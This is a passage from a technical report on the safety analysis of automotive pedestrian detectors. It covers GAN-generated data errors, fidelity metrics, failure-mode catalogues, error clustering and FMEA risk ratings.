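| Training data | Missing rare cases, wrong content under old labels, artificial patterns | The detector misses people or reports people who are not there | Train with and without the generated images, then compare the results on real images for each class |
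| Test data | Erased people, or people who are easier to see than in reality | The test invents failures or hides them | Compare errors on real and generated images of the same scenes |
| On board | Erased or added people, late images, forecasts that omit a manoeuvre | The car fails to brake, or brakes for no reason, within moments | Compare detections on the raw and the enhanced image, and test forecasts on recorded rare manoeuvres |

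Errors in GAN-generated training data are the furthest from causing harm, since the detector may still learn correctly from the rest of the data, and tests on real images can expose the problem. Errors in GAN-generated test data do not cause wrong outputs by themselves, but they do harm when they hide a weakness in a detector that a team then releases, or when they lead the team to spend time on failures that do not exist. There is the least time to catch an error when the GAN runs on board.

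### Generated training data

Xu and colleagues found that GAN images can help a great deal. Working at Volkswagen, they recorded about eight hours of driving on Californian highways and labelled 3,959 images, only 299 of them taken at night. They trained YOLOv5 detectors on 3,511 real day images plus varying numbers of night images, then measured the detectors' mean average precision on 148 real night images.

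| Training images | Score at night |
|---|---|
| Real day images only | 0.205 |
| With 150 generated night images | 0.343 |
| With 150 real night images | 0.379 |
| With 3,511 generated night images | 0.445 |

The generated images more than doubled the night score, while the score on day images stayed about the same. However, the GAN was trained on 1,800 unlabelled pairs of day and night images, so the team still had to collect night images, even though it didn't have to label them. The score also leaves out pedestrians and gives equal weight to cars, large vehicles and motorbikes, although the night test images contained only 12 motorbikes.

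Generated images often contain artificial patterns, such as semi-regular noise. If only the night images in the training set have these patterns, a detector can learn to rely on them. Xu and colleagues therefore added generated day images, so that the patterns appeared in both. The night score rose from 0.445 to 0.450 and the day score from 0.643 to 0.655. These gains are too small to show that the remedy works.

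The same team's work on sharp cut-ins, in which a vehicle abruptly changes lane in front of the car, gives stronger evidence of a spurious cue. They had only 11 real video clips of cut-ins and kept them all for testing, so they trained a classifier with recurrent layers on artificial ones. The classifier recognised 35% of the real cut-ins after training on real video with a generated vehicle pasted in, and 66% after training on clips whose entire frames were generated by the GAN. Xu and colleagues believe that colour differences around the pasted vehicles distracted the classifier from the vehicles' motion. A single test clip shifts the result by nine percentage points, so the exact figures mean little.

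Horn and Janssen studied what goes wrong in individual images. Their system exchanges one traffic sign for another in a photo. It converts the photo into a cartoon, estimates the sign's position and angle, swaps the icon and converts the cartoon back. They found three failure modes:

- **Wrong pose.** The system misjudges the angle or position of the sign, often because the cartoon is imperfect or the sign has an unusual font.
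- **Failed style transfer.** The CycleGAN paints an extra icon into the image, for example, or is thrown off by a background of a similar colour to the sign.
- **Poor fit.** The new sign does not match its surroundings, for instance in lighting or contrast.

None of these failures was particularly frequent, but they ruled out fully automatic use. To find the bad images, Horn and Janssen rated all 215,000 generated signs, 5,000 for each of 43 types, with a classifier trained on real photos. They ran this classifier repeatedly with random units switched off and recorded how often it classified each sign correctly. After removing the worst-rated images of each type, they could train a convolutional network on the best 5% without losing accuracy on 6,315 real photos. The GAN's discriminator was less useful for rating images because, according to Horn and Janssen, it is tuned to the most unrealistic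 features of the generator it trained with.

Such a filter can also remove useful images, because it favours signs that an existing classifier already recognises. It may discard a correct image of a difficult case, such as a half-hidden sign at dusk. Horn and Janssen also leave open whether the ratings would be reliable for types of sign that the classifier has never seen. A team that filters pedestrian images in this way should check how many images of people at night or behind obstacles remain.

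### Generated test data

Content errors can make a detector look worse than it is. If a translator erases 5% of the labelled people and the detector misses 10% of those who remain, the measured miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%. But if the translator makes people brighter than they would be at night, the measured miss rate can be lower than the rate on the road.

Xu and colleagues took a detector trained only on day images and tested it on 149 real night images and 149 day images that a GAN had turned into night scenes.

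| Class | Objects, real night | Score, real night | Objects, generated night | Score, generated night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,055 | 0.189 | 996 | 0.392 |
| Large vehicles | 227 | 0.132 | 180 | 0.051 |
| Motorbikes | 12 | 0.294 | 21 | 0.119 |
| All | 2,294 | 0.205 | 1,197 | 0.188 |

The overall scores nearly agree, but only because the differences in individual classes cancel out. On the generated images, the detector looked twice as good at finding cars and less than half as good at finding large vehicles. The two sets show different scenes, so the scenes rather than the GAN may explain these differences, and Xu and colleagues call the result inconclusive. But they found that in both sets the detector mistook the lower half of a truck for a car, probably because the headlights lit only that part.

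Rosenzweig and colleagues avoided the problem of different scenes by making a synthetic twin for each real image. They took 500 street images in which annotators had assigned every pixel to a class, and used a GAN called vid2vid to generate new images from these label maps alone. Each real image and its twin therefore have the same labels, with cars and pedestrians in the same places. The researchers then ran a segmentation network, which predicts the class of each pixel, on both versions.

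For cars and pedestrians, the network's scores on real and synthetic images had a correlation of about 0.7, so the synthetic score accounts for about half of the variation in the real one. For the average score of a whole image, the correlation was 0.40, or 0.46 in a larger set of 15,000 images, so the synthetic score accounts for only 16% to 21% of the variation.

Rosenzweig and colleagues trained a simple classifier to determine from the network's output whether the input was real or synthetic. It usually could, and its average accuracy was higher when it was given only the network's errors. The network therefore fails differently on synthetic images than on real ones, though synthetic tests can still give a rough idea of which images are difficult. A team could use these tests to find candidate weaknesses and then look for real images that confirm each one.

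Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, counted hidden and invented failures directly. A failure is hidden if, for example, a detector misses a nearby car in the real image but finds it in the synthetic one, and invented if the detector finds the car only in the real image. When the two kinds are equal in number, the synthetic test still gives the correct miss rate, so a team should count them separately.

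### What "realistic" should mean

Cheng and colleagues distinguish four kinds of fidelity, meaning closeness to reality. Each compares a synthetic image with a possible real image of the same scene:

- **Input fidelity:** the pixels are similar.
- **Feature fidelity:** the network's inner layers respond similarly.
- **Output fidelity:** the network's outputs are similar.
- **Safety-aware fidelity:** the outputs agree on the objects that matter for safety.

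Images with similar pixels are guaranteed to produce similar outputs only if the network is robust to pixel changes of that size. Under safety-aware fidelity, a blurred pedestrian 200 metres from a slow car is acceptable. The value of this criterion depends on how engineers decide which objects matter. Cheng and colleagues used an object's size in the image as a stand-in for its importance, a choice they call an oversimplification.

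They also tried to improve the agreement by adjusting the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images. The best of 125 settings produced 3% to 19% fewer disagreements than the worst, depending on the detector and the image generator. They chose and scored the settings on the same 90 pairs of images, so the gain on new images may be smaller. The best setting also differed between detectors, so a test set tuned for one detector may work less well for its successor.

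Lambertenghi and Stocco examined whether common image-quality metrics predict how driving networks behave. They used two GANs, CycleGAN and pix2pix, to make simulator images look real, and compared the results with real images of the same scenes. They had 1,064 image pairs for vehicle detection and 197 for lane keeping, the latter from a model car on an indoor track. They correlated 13 metrics with the networks' errors.

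The Fréchet inception distance is a popular metric that uses an image classifier to extract features from a set of real images and a set of generated ones, then compares the average and spread of the features in each set. Its correlation with the prediction error was 0.64 for lane keeping and 0.24 for vehicle detection, and neither was statistically significant. Because the metric summarises whole sets, losing a mode that holds 1% of the data will usually change it very little.

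Metrics for single images were even less consistent. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is high when two images have similar pixels, so higher values should go with smaller errors. They did for lane keeping with CycleGAN (correlations between −0.33 and −0.45). But for vehicle detection with pix2pix, the correlations were between 0.30 and 0.35, so images with more accurate pixels went with larger errors.

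A metric tailored to the task did better. Lambertenghi and Stocco trained a segmentation network on the relevant classes and measured only how well the translated image preserved the vehicles, or the road for lane keeping. The correlation with prediction errors always had the expected sign, ranging from 0.15 to 0.57 for vehicle detection and from 0.31 to 0.44 for lane keeping. Even a correlation of 0.57 explains only about a third of the variation in errors, so the metric can help a team choose between translators but is too weak to approve individual images. For pedestrian braking, the equivalent metric would measure how well the translated image preserves people.

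### Searching for failures with a GAN

A search algorithm can look for situations in which a network fails, instead of testing it on random images. In Attaoui and colleagues' method, the algorithm varies the position and direction of the car in a simulator. A GAN turns the simulator's label map into a realistic image, which a segmentation network then processes. The algorithm keeps an image if the network recognises cars poorly in it and the image differs from those already found.

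The median overlap for cars was 77%, compared with 85% for randomly chosen generated images, and in a quarter of the images the network identified no car pixel correctly. According to Attaoui and colleagues, retraining on images found this way raised the network's accuracy by eight percentage points.

The search can also collect the GAN's errors. If the GAN removes the cars from an image, that image gets the worst possible score, so a search for low scores will tend to select such images even if they are rare. Attaoui and colleagues therefore discard an image if the network scores more than 0.1 better on the plain simulator version than on the GAN version, because the GAN may have removed a car. This filter is useful, but if the network fails on both versions, the image passes even if the car is gone. The filter also rejects a correct image if its greater realism reveals a genuine weakness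 in the network, which is what the method is meant to find.

They also observed that distant cars tend to disappear when the GAN generates an image, because its training data contained no cars of only a few pixels. They consider such cars irrelevant to the driving task. The same may not be true of pedestrians, who are much smaller than cars. SMIRK's requirements, for example, cover people up to 80 metres away.

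### GANs on board

Lambertenghi and Stocco mention GANs that remove raindrops, blur or haze from camera images, though they did not test any. In a car, such an enhancer could process images before they reach the pedestrian detector. It cannot recover what the camera did not record, so it fills gaps with what its training data make likely. If a raindrop covers a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, the most likely filling is more road. The detector then receives a sharp image with nobody in it, and may report a clear road with more confidence than it would have with the blurred original.

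A car on the road has no labels to check for such an error, but it still has the raw image. It can run the detector on both the raw and enhanced images and treat a disagreement as a warning. This check catches a person who is visible in the raw image and missing from the enhanced one. If the raindrop hides the person in both, only another sensor or an earlier frame can help. Running the detector twice takes more computation, and the enhancer adds its own computing time.

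A GAN that predicts motion produces a set of possible paths by starting from different random numbers. Suppose 10% of people standing at a certain kerb step into the road. A predictor with mode collapse may forecast that everyone waits, however many paths it generates, so its forecasts would not trigger braking. Even a perfect predictor can miss the dangerous path by chance. If it generates 20 paths, the probability that none of them enters the road is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. It takes 44 paths to bring this below 1%.

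Engineers often score pedestrian path predictors using only the forecast path closest to what the person did. This does not penalise a predictor for forecasting dangerous paths that never happen, and if most people wait, a predictor that has collapsed to forecasting only waiting still gets a good average score. Engineers should therefore test the predictor separately on recordings of people who stepped out, and check what share of the forecast paths enter the road.

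### What changes with diffusion models

Diffusion models avoid the failures caused by training two networks against each other. During training, a developer adds a known amount of noise to a real image, and the network estimates that noise, with the squared error of the estimate as the loss. Training is more stable than in a generative adversarial network because there is no discriminator to keep changing the target or to become so accurate that the gradient vanishes.

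Diffusion models have a lower risk of mode collapse than generative adversarial networks because they train directly on the real images. If 1% of those images show pedestrians at night, so do 1% of the training examples, and errors on these examples produce gradients that improve how the network handles them. These examples still carry only 1% of the weight, so the model may draw pedestrians at night less well than other scenes. A diffusion model also cannot supply cases that are missing from its training data. Settings that make images follow the prompt closely can reduce variety again.

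Images made by diffusion models also contain content errors. Cheng and colleagues used ControlNet, which guides a diffusion model with an edge map or a depth map, to make synthetic versions of 90 real street images. They made another set by applying style transfer to simulator images. Even with the best image settings, the detector Faster R-CNN gave inconsistent results 475 times with edge maps and 592 times with depth maps, compared with 215 times for the style-transferred simulator images. This shows that a diffusion model can produce test images that hide or falsely indicate many failures. It does not show that diffusion models are worse than GANs, because the experiment included no GAN.

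When Cheng and colleagues instead generated images from text descriptions with DALL-E 3, they could not precisely control how many vehicles appeared or where. They had to label the new images by hand, which avoids outdated labels but loses much of the labor saving. They could no longer compare individual objects, so they compared miss rates for nearby objects.

A diffusion model takes many steps to produce an output, which makes late outputs more likely when it runs on board. Developers can train a faster version that needs only a few steps. Some methods use a discriminator for this training, and unstable training and mode collapse can then return.

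## Catalogues of failure modes and whether they can be complete

Engineers who analyse a pedestrian detector can start from catalogues of what goes wrong with neural networks, published by researchers and standards bodies. Some list weaknesses of networks and their development, others list root causes, and others list the ways an output can deviate from its intended function. The kind of item a catalogue lists matters more than the catalogue's length, because it determines what the catalogue leaves out.

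### Weaknesses of networks

In 2020, Willers and colleagues listed nine "safety concerns" about deep learning in perception. A 2024 Bosch paper, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, revised the list. It kept six concerns, widened two, added two, and split the concern that development data may not represent the real world into four. The fourteen concerns fall into four categories.

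| Category | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | Nobody can specify the ODD in full detail; the data do not cover all of it; the world changes over time |
| Data | Information leaks between training and test data; labels are poor; the data are biased; the data come from a different domain, such as another camera or a simulator |
| Network | Choices in building the model have side effects; uncertainty estimates are unreliable; the network is brittle; its workings are incomprehensible |
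| Evaluation | Intention, specification and trained behaviour diverge; metrics ignore safety; predictions in rare cases are unknown |

A brittle network is one whose output can change greatly when the input changes in ways that leave its meaning the same.

Abrecht and colleagues list weaknesses instead of wrong outputs because the same wrong output can have different origins, which need different remedies. If a detector misses wheelchair users because the training data contain few of them, more data should help. If it misses someone because of a printed adversarial pattern, developers might instead train on such patterns or add a second sensor. A list of weaknesses is also reusable across projects, whereas remedies usually need adapting to each system.

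The list mixes causes of wrong outputs with obstacles to finding them. The 2020 definition included both, since a concern could be the root of a functional insufficiency or a black-box trait that makes safety hard to assess. The 2024 definition includes only the first kind, but at least four of the fourteen entries belong mainly to the second: leakage, incomprehensibility, metrics that do not account for safety, and unknown predictions in rare cases. An engineer who enters "incomprehensible" as a failure mode in an FMEA cannot list a resulting effect on the car, because a detector may find every pedestrian even if nobody understands how it works.

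In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, a 2020 paper from Valeo and Volkswagen on highly automated driving, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger sort the weaknesses of neural networks into five categories by where they become apparent. Lack of generalization and lack of robustness show when the input changes, lack of explainability shows in the internal workings, lack of plausibility in the output, and lack of efficiency in the demands on hardware. They claim that these categories cover network insufficiencies comprehensively.

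Sämann and colleagues list the resulting errors separately, which makes their scheme easier to use in an FMEA. Their examples are false detections, missed detections, wrong sizes or positions, unreliable confidence and long computation times. They do not mention a correctly placed box with the wrong class, but they do not present their examples as a complete list. Lack of explainability does not by itself produce any of these errors, so it is again an obstacle to assurance. Lack of efficiency can produce one of them, a late output, but Abrecht and colleagues treat lateness as a property to test rather than a separate kind of weakness.

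### Root causes in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 classifies problems by origin. In Mickle and Nelson's account, insufficiencies of an AI model come from the data, the model's design or the specification of its requirements. The standard also covers faults, such as a flipped memory bit. Abrecht and colleagues leave faults out because they assume a system that is otherwise free of them. Sämann and colleagues have five categories, but a corrupted weight doesn't fit any of them.

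Knowing the root cause of a failure can help identify who has to act. Suppose a detector misses people at dusk. If the specification for the training set omitted dusk, the engineers who wrote it have to change it. If it required dusk images and the recording team collected too few, the problem is in the data. If the network shrinks each image so much that a distant person covers only a few pixels, the problem is in the design.

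A miss can belong to more than one class, since an omission in the specification usually leads to a gap in the data. A team should therefore agree on a rule for classifying misses, such as recording the earliest cause it can identify.

### Departures from the function

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the output. The chemical industry developed the method for pipework, where a team applies guidewords such as "more" and "less" to properties of a flow, like pressure. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted the guidewords to perception. They dropped "before" and "after" because they care about what the vehicle's model of its surroundings contains, not the order in which it got there. They added "intermittent" after studying real malfunctions.

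| Guideword | Example in pedestrian braking |
|---|---|
| No or not | A person gets no box |
| Less | Several people in a group get no box |
| Part of | The system finds one person but not the one half hidden behind them |
| More | Reflections in a glass front produce several false people |
| As well as | The system reports one person who is not there |
| Other than | The system classifies a person as a static object |
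| Reverse | The system reports a person as moving away when they are approaching |
| Early | The system identifies a person sooner than necessary and brakes needlessly |
| Late | The system identifies a person too late for safe braking |
| Intermittent | A person's box appears, disappears and reappears |

Molloy and McDermid illustrate the guidewords with real cases. A Tesla misidentified the moon as an amber traffic light ("other than"), and a system for detecting airport taxiway centre lines also marked joints in the concrete ("more"). In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the car's system identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact ("late"). Before that, it had repeatedly changed its classification of her ("intermittent"), and each change made the software discard her previous path.

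The analysis goes through these steps:

1. Describe a driving scenario, such as keeping to the lane on a motorway.
2. List the functions involved and the information each one needs, such as the lane markings.
3. Apply every guideword to every piece of information.
4. For each deviation, record the hazard, the situation, the consequences and credible causes.
5. Derive a safety requirement where the deviation is dangerous.

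For example, applying "less" to lane markings describes a car that recognises too few of them and may drive into oncoming traffic. Applying "reverse" to the distance to the car ahead gives a negative distance, which is impossible for a forward-facing sensor, so the software must detect and reject such values.

The method is weakest at identifying causes. In the lane-keeping example, the same entry, "incorrect interpretation of camera data", appears in many rows. An engineer can learn from it that the network may be at fault, but not which conditions, such as rain or worn lane markings, make the error likely.

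Carmakers already have a similar list in the 2019 FMEA handbook from the industry groups AIAG (United States) and VDA (Germany). It gives seven failure modes: a function can be absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding or delayed. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) examines how well these modes suit AI components.

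They mainly distinguish continuous outputs, which are measured on a scale, from categorical ones, which come from a fixed set. A traffic sign reader, for example, gives the speed limit as a category and the distance to the sign as a continuous value. The reported distance can exceed the true one, but reading 80 instead of 50 is just a wrong value, which they classify as partial function. The modes "degraded" and "exceeding" therefore do not apply to categorical outputs. They also added an eighth mode, "early function", partly because different teams might otherwise classify an early output differently.

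Late outputs are harder to classify. An older classification grades a delay by its consequences, but Campean and colleagues object that this makes engineers judge failure modes and effects at the same time. They want the timing requirement to state which failure mode a delay of a given length counts as. They tested the extended list only by analysing the traffic sign reader on paper, which shows that the list is usable but not that it helps engineers find more failure modes.

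### The same missed pedestrian in six catalogues

Catalogues of failure modes classify the case in which a detector with no hardware fault returns no bounding box for a person in a dark coat who steps into the road at dusk.

| Catalogue | Entry |
|---|---|
| Willers and colleagues | Data that do not represent the real world, or brittleness |
| Abrecht and colleagues | Insufficient coverage, biased data, domain mismatch or brittleness |
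| Sämann and colleagues | Lack of generalization as the weakness, missed detection as the error |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data, design or specification |
| Molloy and McDermid | "No or not" or "part of", but "late" or "intermittent" if other frames show the person |
| AIAG/VDA, as extended by Campean and colleagues | No function or partial function |

Sämann and colleagues treat changes in lighting as a generalization problem and use "robustness" only for disturbances such as dirt on the lens. Abrecht and colleagues list illumination among the changes that reveal brittleness. Two teams could therefore classify the same missed detection as different weaknesses and choose different remedies, one collecting dusk images and the other training the network to tolerate darker versions of its existing images.

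The last row of the table depends on how engineers describe the function. If the detector must return a box for each person, a missing box means the function is absent. If it must report the road as either occupied or clear, "clear" is a wrong value and so a partial function. Engineers therefore need to define the output before they can use the list consistently.

The catalogues differ more if a flipped bit caused the miss. The guideword and the function failure mode stay the same because the output is the same. ISO/PAS 8800 now classifies the cause as a fault, while the three lists of weaknesses have no suitable entry for it. The obvious solution for an FMEA is to take its failure modes from the lists of deviations and its causes from the other catalogues.

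### Gaps for recurrent networks and GANs

All six catalogues cover recurrent networks less well than feedforward ones. Abrecht and colleagues explicitly exclude recurrent networks and feedback loops. Their entry on brittleness includes detections that flicker between video frames, but no entry covers a bad measurement that stays in a network's state. Willers and colleagues define deep networks broadly enough to include recurrent ones, yet none of their nine concerns deals with a network's state. Sämann and colleagues mention recurrent networks only as a design option that uses the continuity of video.

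Guidewords work better here because they require only an output. "Reverse" fits a forecast in which a person walks away from the road instead of towards it, and "more" fits a forecast speed that is too high. But if one bad measurement makes ten consecutive forecasts too fast, the worksheet lists ten separate deviations without linking them. Engineers have to add the causes themselves, such as a corrupted state, a start with no history or a sequence longer than those in training.

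No catalogue has an entry for mode collapse. Abrecht and colleagues come closest to covering GANs, because they list unrepresentative synthetic data under domain mismatch, which fits the artificial patterns in generated images. If a GAN erases a pedestrian but the bounding box remains, their category of poor labelling is a better match, since it includes labels produced by algorithms. If a detector is trained on the output of a collapsed generator, the root cause under ISO/PAS 8800 is in the data.

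One could also apply the guidewords to a generated dataset as a whole. "Part of" would then describe a set with no pedestrians at night, and "as well as" a set with people the GAN added. Molloy and McDermid did not design the guidewords for this, but analysts can use them to ask the right questions about a dataset.

### Finding groups in a network's own errors

Engineers can collect the images on which a network fails and look for what they have in common, rather than starting from a list. Doing this by eye is slow when there are thousands of images. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023), a doctoral thesis written with the sensor company IEE, presents HUDD, a method that automates the sorting.

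HUDD groups images by which parts of the network influenced the wrong output. It measures this influence with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output and distributes relevance backwards. A unit *i* receives

*R*ᵢ = Σₖ (*z*ᵢₖ / Σⱼ *z*ⱼₖ) × *R*ₖ,

where *R*ₖ is the relevance of unit *k* in the next layer and *z*ᵢₖ is how much unit *i* contributed to it. In a linear layer, this contribution is the activation of unit *i* times the weight of the connection, counting only positive weights. If a unit with a relevance of 0.6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units, they get 0.4 and 0.2. The relevance values of all units in a layer form its heatmap. The method then works as follows:

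1. Compute heatmaps of the internal layers for every test image on which the network failed.
2. For each layer, calculate the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of images, as the square root of the summed squared differences.
3. Merge similar images into clusters step by step, and stop where further clusters would hardly reduce the differences within them.
4. Keep the layer with the most uniform clusters.
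5. Have an engineer look at a few images from each cluster and name the common cause.

Fahmy tested the method on six networks. Five analyse faces or eyes, and four of those five are for monitoring drivers. The sixth reads traffic signs. The table is based on the assumption that an engineer inspects five images per cluster.

| Task | Failing images | Clusters | Share of images to inspect | Clusters with a plausible cause |
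|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 13 of 15 |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 8 of 14 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | Not assessed |
| Glasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | Not assessed |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | Not assessed |

The thesis gives the number of clusters for gaze direction as both 15 and 16. The last column covers only three networks because the assessment needed simulated images with known settings and a list of settings likely to cause failures. A cluster passed if one of the listed settings varied at least 50% less within the cluster than among all failing images, and if that setting's average in the cluster was close to a value considered unsafe.

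The criterion for "close" is generous for head pose. The unsafe angles divide the range into intervals, and an average counts as close if it lies within a quarter of the interval's length from either end, so half of all possible angles qualify. The engineers also listed the unsafe settings from what they already knew, so the last column mostly shows how often HUDD rediscovered expected causes.

In the two head-pose clusters that failed the assessment, the faces had visible white teeth, which stand out in grey pictures and never appeared in the training images. The list of unsafe settings did not include visible teeth. Clusters with an expected cause can also be useful, because they show what kind of remedy is needed. One gaze-direction cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead. This setting was on the list, but the network had no class for it. More training images alone would not fix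 this, because the developers first have to add the class.

Fahmy also used the clusters to choose new images for retraining. This raised accuracy by 0.3 to 30.2 percentage points, compared with changes of −0.2 to 28.8 points for the same number of randomly chosen images. HUDD did better on every network, which suggests that the clusters capture real causes. But the similar ranges suggest that much of the gain came from having more images.

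None of the six networks draws boxes around an unknown number of objects, as a pedestrian detector does. When a detector misses a person, there is no box from which to trace relevance backwards, so engineers would have to start from the low score the detector computed at the person's labelled position. If the annotator also missed the person, the image is left out of the analysis.

The clustering method needs further changes to work on recurrent networks and GANs. The cause of a recurrent network's bad forecast may be in an earlier frame, so engineers would have to cluster whole sequences. A GAN's generator usually has no single correct output, so there is no ready-made set of failing images to cluster.

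### Whether a catalogue can be complete

An FMEA can rate only the failure modes and causes that someone has listed on the worksheet. Abrecht and colleagues consider it impossible to anticipate all rare cases on the road. The 21 properties of people and scenes that Smajić studied, with only three levels each, give 3²¹ or about ten billion combinations, and these do not specify the exact pixels. Willers and colleagues add that a network responds to the pixels and not to their meaning. A scene that looks ordinary to an engineer may be highly unusual for the network, so engineers cannot reliably find its weaknesses by imagining difficult scenes.

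The history of the catalogues supports this objection. The AIAG/VDA handbook says its seven modes are not an exclusive list, and Campean and colleagues soon added an eighth. Molloy and McDermid added a guideword because of malfunctions in the field. Bosch's list grew from nine entries to fourteen, although mostly by splitting or rewording old ones.

A list of failure modes can be complete, however, if it covers only a single output. Each person in view either has a bounding box or does not. If there is a box, its class, position, score and arrival time are each acceptable or unacceptable. Any box that matches nobody is a false detection. Working through these cases also exposes gaps in existing lists. For example, a list that includes "overconfident" but not "underconfident" omits the case where a score is so low that later software wrongly gives the radar priority over the camera.

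This kind of completeness is limited to the properties that engineers have listed, so a detector that also reports which way a person is facing has further failure modes. Flickering detections become visible only over several frames, and mode collapse only in a large set of images. Molloy and McDermid also leave for future work failures that affect several sensors or functions at once. Above all, the failure mode "missing" covers every missed pedestrian without specifying which pedestrians the detector misses.

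Clustering can answer that last question and reveal causes nobody expected, such as the white teeth. But it only works on failures in the test set. Suppose a certain kind of pedestrian makes up one in 100,000 people. A random test set of 10,000 people has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If there are 1,000 such kinds, together 1% of all people, then about 905 will be absent from the test set, about 90 will appear once, and about five will appear more than once. A single image is not enough to form a cluster, so the method would miss nearly all of these kinds even if the detector failed on every one of them.

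Engineers can add rare cases with staged recordings or simulated images. Willers and colleagues warn against mixing these into the test set used to estimate overall performance, because that estimate is valid only if the images are a random sample of what the car will encounter. Keeping the rare cases in a separate set avoids this problem, but that set contains only cases somebody thought of.

Abrecht and colleagues point out that a network may handle a rare case correctly even if its training data contained nothing similar. They also explain that ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to monitor vehicles in use for new risks, but not to list every scenario. Electric scooters pose one such risk because many datasets contain no scooter riders. A detector will generally classify these riders as pedestrians, and a motion predictor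 may then predict that they will move at walking pace.

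## Rating failure modes in an FMEA worksheet

FMEA rates failure modes so that a team can decide which to work on first. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025), the US armed forces formalised the method in 1949, and it later spread to NASA and carmakers.

Clause 13 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety analysis. According to Pitale and colleagues, the standard requires this analysis in every phase of development, but its guidance on individual techniques is only informative. Engineers can therefore use FMEA, another method or several together.

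### The seven steps and one finished row

VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association, describes FMEA in seven steps. For a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, they could look like this:

1. **Planning.** The team sets the scope, here the detector and its links to the braking function.
2. **Structure.** It lists the system's parts and interfaces, with the braking function above the detector and the training set and chip below it.
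3. **Functions.** It gives each part a function. The detector has to return a box for every person within 80 metres.
4. **Failures.** It works out how each function can fail and links causes, failure modes and effects into chains.
5. **Risk.** It rates severity, occurrence and detection with the controls that already exist.
6. **Optimization.** It chooses measures, each with a person in charge and a deadline, and rates occurrence and detection again once the measures are in place.
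7. **Documentation.** It records the results.

Each rating runs from 1 to 10, and 10 is always the worst. A detection rating of 10 therefore means the problem will almost certainly go unnoticed. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

The table shows one row of the worksheet, turned on its side, with illustrative ratings.

| Column | Entry |
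|---|---|
| Failure mode | No box for a person in several frames in a row |
| Effect | The car does not brake and hits the person |
| Severity | 10 |
| Cause | Too few training images of people in dark clothes at dusk |
| Existing prevention | The data specification requires day and night images |
| Occurrence | 6 |
| Existing test | Average miss rate over all test images |
| Detection | 8 |
| RPN | 10 × 6 × 8 = 480 |
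| Measures | Train on more dusk images, and test dusk images separately |
| New RPN | 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 |

The first detection rating is poor because a rare group of people hardly affects an average. Severity stays at 10, since neither measure changes what happens when the car fails to brake. A flipped memory bit can cause the same failure mode and effect, but it would get its own row because its occurrence and detection ratings don't depend on dusk images.

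Younus and colleagues reproduce a hardware example from the AIAG/VDA handbook. In a window lifter, a plastic part that holds the motor's brushes bends, so the motor sometimes connects the wrong coils and the window moves too slowly. An engineer can measure how far the part bends. In the detector row, the cause is a gap in the data, which nobody can find by inspecting the weights. The team has to look at the dataset and test results for dusk, so its ratings depend on having the right test images.

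### An end-to-end driving model

Pitale and colleagues fill in an FMEA for a reference design of a driving model that combines parts of two published models, GAIA-2 and GenAD. The model accepts text commands, compresses camera images into a smaller set of numbers, predicts how the scene will develop and computes a path for the car. The analysis requires access to these internal parts, because a worksheet that treats the whole model as a single component could list only its final outputs.

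They connect the traditional guidewords for software failures to driving through a middle layer of general AI failure modes:

| Guideword | AI failure mode | In driving |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect value | Hallucination | Phantom pedestrians on the motorway |
| Incorrect value or timing | Temporal reasoning failure | Wrong forecasts of other road users' motion in a snowstorm |
| Missing value | Dataset staleness | The model does not know about e-scooters |
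| Value too high or too low | Constraint adherence failure | A 90-degree turn at motorway speed |

The middle layer should make the list reusable, because a hospital system can also hallucinate, though the consequences differ. But the layer lists causes, such as a stale dataset, alongside wrong outputs, so the same problem can appear twice.

The worksheet has eight rows. "Activations" are the network's intermediate results, which developers can quantize, or round, just like the weights.

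| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | RPN after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination from quantized activations | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Mispredicted motion | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Stale dataset | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 | 54 |
| Hallucination from limited training data | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 | 54 |
| Missed features from quantized weights | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |
| Physically impossible manoeuvre | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |
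| Misread text command | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Corrupted data | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | 40 |

The ratings are expert judgements. Pitale and colleagues explain only the three highest RPNs. They gave hallucination from quantized activations a detection rating of 4 because rounding can produce objects that look plausible.

The design includes three added components to reduce the risk. A policy monitor estimates how uncertain the model is and whether the input is unlike its training data. A safety evaluator rejects paths that break rules or the laws of physics. An arbitrator then picks the path with the highest confidence among those that pass both checks. The other measures, such as cleaning the data and training the network with rounded numbers from the start, are taken during development.

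After these measures, every detection rating is 1 and the severity and occurrence ratings are unchanged, so each RPN has been divided by its old detection rating. No experiment supports the reductions. A detection rating of 1 implies that hardly any phantom pedestrians would get past the monitor, but networks often estimate their own uncertainty unreliably. Some measures also seem to improve the wrong rating. Training with rounded numbers should make rounding errors rarer, which would lower the occurrence rating, but it does not make the remaining errors easier to detect. Pitale and colleagues acknowledge that the new components take computing time and could delay the output.

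### Analysing the development process

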